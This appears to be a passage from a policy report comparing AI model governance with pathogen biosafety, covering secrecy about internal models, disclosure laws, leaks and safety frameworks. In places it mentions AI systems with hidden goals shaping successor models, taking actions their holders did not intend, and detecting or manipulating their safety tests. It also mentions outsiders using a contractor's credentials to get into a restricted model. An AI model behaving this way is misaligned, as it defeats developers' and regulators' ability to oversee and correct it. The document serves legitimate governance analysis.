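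Accidents need a separate term in the estimate because a model can be exposed without any employee deciding to reveal it, as Mythos was in March. If there were also a 3% chance each month that an accident or incident exposed the model, the chance that 50 people would keep it secret for six months would fall from 97% to about 81%. For 2,000 people, it would fall from 30% to 25%. A developer that has already cut the number of insiders therefore has more to gain from preventing mistakes than from cutting the number further.

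A model restricted to 50 people also can't directly help thousands of engineers. Anthropic got a lot of use out of Model 2 because many staff used it, but wide use makes a model harder to keep secret. This trade-off may weaken as AI agents take over more of the work, because 50 people directing thousands of agents could get much of the benefit while few people know about the model.

The formula treats a secret as either kept or lost, but leaks are often partial. An employee might tell a rival or a foreign government, and the public would still know nothing. Or a newspaper might report that a strong model exists without learning what it can do, as happened in November.

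### What developers must disclose

Some laws now require developers to tell the authorities about risks from their internal models, but none of the rules below generally requires developers to disclose publicly that such models exist.

| Rule | Duty for a model used only internally | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | A state emergency office |
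| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act | Generally none | Nobody |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None, though developers may volunteer | Federal agencies |

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with a very large amount of computing power. A company must publish a safety report before or when it deploys a new model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and giving it to somebody mainly to evaluate or develop it doesn't count. The law therefore lets a developer use a model heavily for its own work without publishing a report.

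Companies must publish a general framework that covers risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They send summaries of their assessments only to the state, and the public can't get them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, but amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

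The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may keep quiet about a model, but it risks breaking the law if it falsely denies having a dangerous one.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so an intrusion that hurts nobody would often fall outside the definition, unless it caused catastrophic damage or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the earlier version. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

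New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this. It requires the same confidential summaries but lets the new office share them with other government bodies. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also file a statement about their owners and contacts, but not a list of their models. The new office can add reporting requirements (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), so it could close some of these gaps.

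#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers who place general-purpose models on the European market. Its explanatory text generally excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Model 2 seems hard to classify because it writes code and generates data that may help Anthropic build products it sells in Europe.

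A developer that plans to sell a very large model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU AI Act's computing threshold, which may happen before training ends. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks developers to assess serious risks during development and to give the Commission a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. Officials may therefore know about a future product long before the public does without knowing about a stronger model that the company keeps for itself.

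#### Whistleblowers

Employees know much of the information that these laws leave out. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates.

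This provision probably would not protect the people who spoke to Mills, because reporters are not on the list. The amendments also removed contractors, even though contractors were involved in the known leaks of access to Mythos Preview. Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

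EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and in limited cases they protect people who go public. But if the Act doesn't apply to a purely internal model, someone who reveals that model may have no breach to report.

#### The federal order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony because of concerns that a similar policy could weaken the US lead in technology (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026).

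The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold for identifying the most capable models. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

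The 30 days lead up to a release. A developer could presumably volunteer an internal model too, but without a planned release there is no obvious time to review it. The detailed framework might address this. The government finalised it in August but had not published it by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the details that outsiders could not establish. Conner nevertheless describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, which suggests that developers may find it hard to refuse.

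### Should developers keep such models secret?

The best-known argument for secrecy comes from Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thinks openness about safety methods and goals is probably good. He is more doubtful about sharing code, science and possibly capabilities, because this could help competitors catch up just when the leader most needs time.

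Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs four months to make a model safe. It can finish the safety work and still be first. If disclosure helps the rival cut the lead to three months, the developer must either skip some of that work or fall behind. This argument against disclosure assumes that the developer would use its lead for safety, but it could instead use the time to build a more capable model.

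Bostrom had earlier developed a mathematical model of such a race with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In their model, the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety by just enough to stay in front. Real disclosures can encourage this thinking. After Anthropic revealed Model 2, an AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it didn't pause its internal work while others slowed down.

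But secrecy can also make rivals race harder. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and Soviet secrecy helped the belief survive. An AI developer that knows its competitors hide their best models may assume the worst about them. Partial leaks like the one in November could be particularly bad in this respect, because they give rivals reason to worry but too little information to judge how much.

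Keeping a model secret helps protect it against theft and misuse. A criminal can't apply for access to a model that nobody offers, and a spy who doesn't know about it has to search more widely. This protection is weaker against the intelligence agencies of major states, which would watch a leading developer anyway.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the fullest case against developers keeping models for themselves in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Apollo is mainly concerned about a developer using its best model to build the next one. Each model speeds up the work on its successor, so the gap between what the company has and what outsiders know about can widen quickly. A model with hidden harmful goals could influence its successors or the company's systems before anyone outside knew there was a problem. Even if the models behaved as intended, a few people could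 gain economic or political power that nobody else was prepared to check.

By 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. It also found its own test incidents only after a competitor's disclosure. This suggests that a developer's own checks are not enough, though it is not evidence that Model 2 was dangerous.

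Mills reports that some people see a compromise in which the leading companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products built with them. Customers would get better medicines or software without direct access to the models. This would probably reduce misuse, but the companies would keep the dangerous ability and most of the profit. Some employees already fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

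Supporters of secrecy mostly worry about competitors and attackers, while critics mostly worry that no one has both the knowledge and the authority to intervene. Confidential disclosure to a regulator could therefore address much of both concerns. Apollo recommended a similar arrangement, in which companies would set rules for who may use an internal model and for what, have an oversight board review its use, and share selected information with the government.

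California's quarterly summaries are a start, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. The state could learn much more if it also had independent testers use the model and read the incident logs, under the same confidentiality rules. At the leak rate used in the table, adding ten testers to a 50-person group would lower its chance of keeping the secret for six months by less than one percentage point.

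## What the cases share and where pathogens and AI models differ

None of the nine restrictions does well on coverage, leakage, duration and cost at the same time. The row on pathogen data describes a proposal, so its entries are predictions.

| Case | Coverage | Leakage | Duration | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld papers | The papers themselves, but not similar work elsewhere | Dozens of people had read the bird flu drafts | About six months for bird flu, fourteen for the botulinum sequence | People who monitor outbreaks lacked the details |
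| Gain-of-function review | Federally funded experiments, but little private or computational work | Hard to tell, because NIH referred only four projects in over seven years | Changing rules since 2014 | Acceptable projects suspended alongside dangerous ones |
| Select agent rules | Known US holders of listed agents, but not forgotten samples or natural sources | No reported thefts in 2024, but years of mistaken live anthrax shipments | Open-ended | Modest paperwork, and probably less research per dollar |
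| Pathogen data (proposed) | New data only | One copy published abroad would defeat it | Until similar data appear elsewhere | Possible delays in an outbreak |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Chosen organisations, with contractor platforms overlooked | Outsiders got in on the first day | Nine weeks for the whole model; limits on hacking continue | Most security teams had no access at first |
| Verified-user programmes | One developer's models, but not open-weight ones | Unknown, because OpenAI has not published error rates | Continuing | Frequent refusals, and trouble for honest applicants without the usual evidence |
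| Model weights | Most attackers outside government, but not states or sophisticated insiders | LLaMA and a Mistral model leaked; no known theft of a closed frontier model | Until the first public copy | Slower work for the developer's staff |
| Copying from outside | Customers' accounts, but not independent discovery | 28.8 million exchanges alleged in one campaign | Roughly three to ten months until open models catch up | Closer monitoring of customers |
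| Unreleased models | Everyone outside the company | Accidents, staff, incidents and published results have all revealed models | About seven months for GPT-4 | Outsiders can neither use the model nor check its safety |

The leakage column is the least reliable because most of its evidence comes from the holders, who can report only what they notice. Outsiders exposed several of the worst failures, including the live anthrax shipments and the contractors' misuse of an Anthropic key.

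### Common failures

In most of the known leaks, someone with authorised access misused it or passed it on. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model, and forum members reportedly used a contractor's credentials to get into Mythos Preview. If the FBI was right, an Army scientist mailed anthrax grown from a flask in his own care. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that insiders can bypass identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, which makes a model's safeguards less effective. AI developers have an extra weakness because they rely on contractors vetted by other companies. But insiders may be easier to catch than foreign intelligence services, so the known cases probably exaggerate insiders' share of the problem.

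Mistakes were more common than attacks. Dugway's staff thought their anthrax was dead, and one wrong setting left about 50,000 people using Anthropic's models without biological blocking for eleven months. US laboratories reported 273 accidental releases of select agents in 2024 and no thefts. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policy on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, partly because AI will let more people attempt more ambitious experiments. This is a good argument, but attacks can be more dangerous even though they are rarer. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill, while the anthrax letters killed five people. An attacker can choose a crowded place, whereas most laboratory accidents happen in buildings designed to contain them.

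The person who wants to go ahead usually makes the first judgement about whether a restriction applies. Scientists decide whether their own experiments might be dangerous, and developers decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a related problem with the committees that review research on human subjects, whose members regularly have to weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. Self-assessment is a useful start, but it becomes dangerous when nobody else checks the cases where the scientist or developer sees no problem.

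Restrictions also tended to come late. The bird flu teams had finished their experiments before the advisory board saw the papers, and Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview before deciding to withhold it. At the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. That unpredictability helps explain why developers restrict models late, but it does not excuse the delay over bird flu, because the purpose of the research made the danger clear.

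### What makes an AI model easier to control

An AI developer can let people use a model without handing it over, because they need only its answers, whereas a scientist who wants to test a drug against a virus needs the virus itself. This is probably the greatest advantage AI developers have over laboratories. Secure research environments would similarly let the holders of pathogen data keep the data while others analyze it.

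Many developers of biological tools give up this advantage. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source and that a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain. Open release also lets other people reverse a developer's precautions. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers trained the public model on 110 of them and gave it a modest ability to recognise variants that evade immunity.

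A developer that runs its own model can log how people use it, but the logs help only if the developer keeps and reviews them. Laboratory inspectors see a few days of work and a lot of paperwork, and nobody can reconstruct exactly what a scientist did at the bench last year. When Anthropic discovered that its biological blocking had been off, it could search 133 million past exchanges for signs of misuse. That review had weaknesses, but the Army had no comparable record of what nearly 200 laboratories did with its live anthrax.

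Developers can also cut off access to a model at once. Anthropic contained the misused key within 90 minutes of learning about it, while officials who want to recover a dangerous sample have to find it first. But closing an account does not remove the answers a user already has, and the ability to cut off access also makes excessive restrictions easy to impose, as happened with the June export order.

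### What makes an AI model harder to control

Someone can copy a pathogen or a model's weights and leave the original in place. But growing a virus takes equipment and skill, cultures can die, and the copies may mutate. A copied weight file is identical to the original, and whoever has it can send it anywhere. Pathogens fall somewhere between AI models and nuclear fission, which *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts in a similar way: fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread at little cost once their weights are public.

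How a thief can use a stolen copy depends on the field. A model that can hack can be used to attack computers directly, while someone using a model's biological knowledge still has to do difficult laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The need for laboratory skill therefore still offers some protection if a model with biological knowledge leaks, although according to a later analysis, researchers have overstated this barrier.

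A single AI model also spans many fields. The select agent list is workable because each entry names particular organisms or toxins, but the same model may help with vaccine research, programming and breaking into computer systems. Anthropic can separate these abilities by giving Fable and Mythos users different safeguards, but anyone who stole the weights would get all of these abilities.

An AI developer earns money from each new customer, while a laboratory earns nothing by letting outsiders use its anthrax. Commercial interest gives the developer a reason to keep its weights from rivals, but less reason to turn away a paying customer whose purpose is unclear. Laboratory workers also have a personal reason to follow safety rules, since a careless one may be the first to fall ill. *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, an essay about US laboratory guidance, suggests that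 AI rules may need legal force because developers' staff do not face this immediate danger.

Restrictions on AI capabilities stop being useful sooner than restrictions on pathogen samples because rival developers catch up. Securing a smallpox sample can be useful for decades because the sample can remain dangerous that long, but when a developer withholds an AI capability, another often offers something similar within months. The difference is smaller for scientific results, since two teams made transmissible bird flu viruses at about the same time and other laboratories could have repeated the work.

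Finally, an AI model can take actions its holder did not intend, as happened in AISI's hacking exercise and the Hugging Face break-in.

Pathogens can also escape by accident, which is why laboratories need containment as well as security. But a pathogen can't study its containment and plan a way out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests meant to check their behaviour. An AI developer therefore has to assume that safety tests may become less reliable as the model improves, which makes control much harder.

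### Who writes and enforces the rules

US laboratories can be penalized for breaking government rules. Someone who illegally possesses a select agent can go to prison, and a university that breaks the new gain-of-function policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These rules leave gaps, particularly for private research, but a laboratory can't change the select agent list to suit its own research.

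AI developers mostly write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which places a model at the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The policy measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" level includes models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. People can disagree about what assistance is "meaningful" as easily as they disagreed about what a scientist could have "reasonably anticipated".

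*BioTIER* (2026), a paper about testing whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, gives recent examples of such judgements. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 after concluding that it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but found that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping experts develop new ones. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold but not its higher critical level. Both companies took precautions, but their thresholds differed, so these results do not show which model was more dangerous.

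A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic revised or clarified its own three times between April and July 2026, partly because it is hard to define when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Rules for a new technology should change as people learn more, but it is a problem that the company whose products depend on the thresholds also has the final say over them.

Anthropic has disclosed some of its own violations. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company deserves credit for the disclosure, but it decided for itself that the violations were harmless. Its current policy calls for an outside compliance review about once a year, which covers only procedure. Anthropic thinks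 third parties should eventually decide whether developers' arguments for safety are good enough.

Laboratory rules also began partly with scientists and funders. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, NIH pioneered protections for human research subjects at its own hospital before Congress legislated, and leading geneticists later worked with an NIH panel on early guidelines for genetic engineering. AI rules may be developing similarly. GovAI reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But NIH could attach its rules to grants that laboratories needed. No public funder has similar leverage over the leading AI developers, so governments need to legislate sooner than they did for university science.

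China is borrowing more directly from research oversight. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes Chinese measures that require institutional ethics committees and tiered reviews for AI, alongside separate rules for laboratories that handle pathogens. A committee can slow down an overeager team, but if it is part of the developer, it may face the same commercial pressure as the team.

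Developers' policies also govern other people's research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described five cases in which researchers had used Claude to modify viruses. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen dismissed many of the examples as basic research and worried that a company could decide whether such work was dangerous and shut it down. His objection is reasonable even if Anthropic was right about some of the five cases. A private company needs some power to refuse dangerous requests, but scientists should be able to appeal to someone outside it.

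### Patches take less time than vaccines

A restriction is most useful when defenders can fix the underlying weakness while attackers wait. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined a closely related question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, and argued that the answer varies between fields. Five considerations matter:

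1. whether people would get the knowledge without publication
2. whether they could understand and use it
3. whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution
4. whether an effective solution is possible
5. how difficult and expensive it would be to spread the solution

Software flaws often do well on the last two. A company can send the same patch to millions of computers at little extra cost, and disclosure puts pressure on the company to write one. Computer security specialists therefore often favour publishing a flaw, usually after giving the company time to repair it.

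A dangerous virus is a much harder case. Publication may help scientists recognise it and start work on a vaccine, but testing, manufacturing and administering the vaccine still takes time, and took many months for COVID-19. A drug may reach only patients who can afford it or get to a hospital. An attacker who already has the skills and equipment may need less time than the defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that lessons from computer security apply to their field. Some AI capabilities exploit human weaknesses that nobody can patch. If a model can imitate a relative's voice, for example, people may need to change how they check who is calling. Publishing the method would show attackers how to imitate voices long before everyone had learned to make those checks.

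Their argument applies differently to Mythos Preview than to most of the AI research they discussed. The model's most dangerous ability was finding flaws in software, so experience from computer security is directly relevant. Giving defenders early access gave them time to write patches. A similar delay in releasing a biological capability would achieve much less unless governments used the time to develop treatments, improve surveillance or build stockpiles. A developer could therefore relax restrictions on hacking once the important fixes are installed, but keep restrictions on biology for much longer, even if the same model has both abilities.

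Patching has limits besides slow updates. David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that pathogens have a fairly well-defined target, the human body, which doctors have studied extensively. AI can threaten computers, infrastructure, politics and the economy as well as people's bodies. Each software flaw may be easier to fix than a disease, but defenders have far more places to protect.

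### The debate over borrowing from biosafety

People were looking to other dual-use fields for AI rules well before today's models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked which norms from fields such as biology, cryptography and nuclear technology could apply to AI, and how AI differed from those fields. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels. They were meant to require stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability thresholds.

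Biosafety levels match precautions to the danger of an organism and the work done with it. Level 1 covers organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, while Level 4 covers agents that spread through the air and cause life-threatening disease with no known treatment. *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* recommends a similar system for AI, with public summaries of the risks of particular models and regular reassessment. It also describes the principle of taking stricter precautions than may be needed when there is too little evidence to judge the danger.

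By February 2026, Anthropic had found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Scientists can study an organism for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has finished testing it.

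Anthropic responded by taking precautions while the evidence was unclear, much as the laboratory guidance recommends. It also stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future capability levels, which it had come to consider "overly rigid". This gives developers more freedom to use better methods as they appear, but outside reviewers find it harder to judge a flexible argument than to check whether a developer has installed a required control.

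Manheim thinks the differences between biology and AI matter more than the similarities. Pathogen work has established standards, known bodies that receive reports, and decades of experience in preventing accidents. He writes that AI has no body to receive incident reports and no mandatory safety standards. That criticism was fair in 2024 but is now partly out of date, because California requires developers to report some incidents to the state. His broader point still holds, because a reporting office can't supply the tested safety methods that laboratories already have. He also accepts that the comparison can be useful if people remember its limits.

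An analogy's popularity is poor evidence of its accuracy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed comparisons between AI and nuclear technology and found that writers often used them for purposes that did not depend on the two being similar. For example, an analogy can make an ambitious proposal seem legitimate. Biosafety comparisons may do the same, since a policy that sounds like laboratory containment seems more established than it is.

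Some virologists use the comparison to criticise AI companies instead. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells incidents at AI companies as if viruses had escaped from competing laboratories. The satire makes a good point about outside oversight, because the public would not accept a virology laboratory as the only judge of its own leaks. But Rasmussen's claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks is too generous, since the advisory board divided over that question when it reviewed the ferret studies.

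### Which lessons still apply

Matching precautions to danger still makes sense for AI, but a fixed list of dangerous models would quickly go out of date. Regulators could specify what safeguards must prevent, such as a novice getting substantial help with a weapon, and let developers choose the methods. An independent body would then have to test whether those methods work. It should also measure how often they block harmless research, since they can keep doing so for years while the evidence remains unclear.

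Background checks suit some AI jobs better than others. The select agent programme had approved 8,902 people at the end of 2024, while about 50,000 people had used Anthropic's human feedback platforms. An FBI check on every contractor would be slow and would still miss people with bad intentions and clean records. Governments could offer such checks for the much smaller group with access to model weights, and developers could limit contractors to models with the normal safeguards.

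Requiring two people to approve sensitive access is probably more useful for model weights than for pathogens. A second scientist may not notice someone pocketing a tiny sample, while software can block a weight transfer until another employee approves it. Anthropic already requires a second approval. The rule will fail if one administrator can switch it off, so the people who maintain the control also need supervision.

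Inventories work less well for AI models than for pathogens, because a count of authorised copies won't reveal that somebody made another. Decoys may help more. In 2024 Anthropic planned to place fake weight files on its systems, so that opening one would reveal an intrusion. Laboratories can't rely on harmless imitation anthrax in the same way, since a scientist might mistake it for a real sample and ruin an experiment.

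Review before the work begins is useful in both fields, but its timing has to change for AI. The federal review of a potentially dangerous experiment may take 90 days. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If review started only after training and defenders had to wait three months for access, it could use up 43% to 75% of that lead. Reviewers of AI models should start before a large training run, test the model as it develops, and give selected defenders access while they finish. Bloomfield and colleagues' call for guaranteed deadlines and appeals matters even more for AI, where a few weeks can decide whether a restriction was worthwhile.

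The practice of reporting mistakes honestly should carry over from pathogen research to AI almost unchanged. Developers may avoid searching old logs for the same reason that laboratories avoid searching old freezers, so protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes would help in both fields. A report about one missing classifier could lead other developers to check for the same gap before an attacker finds it.
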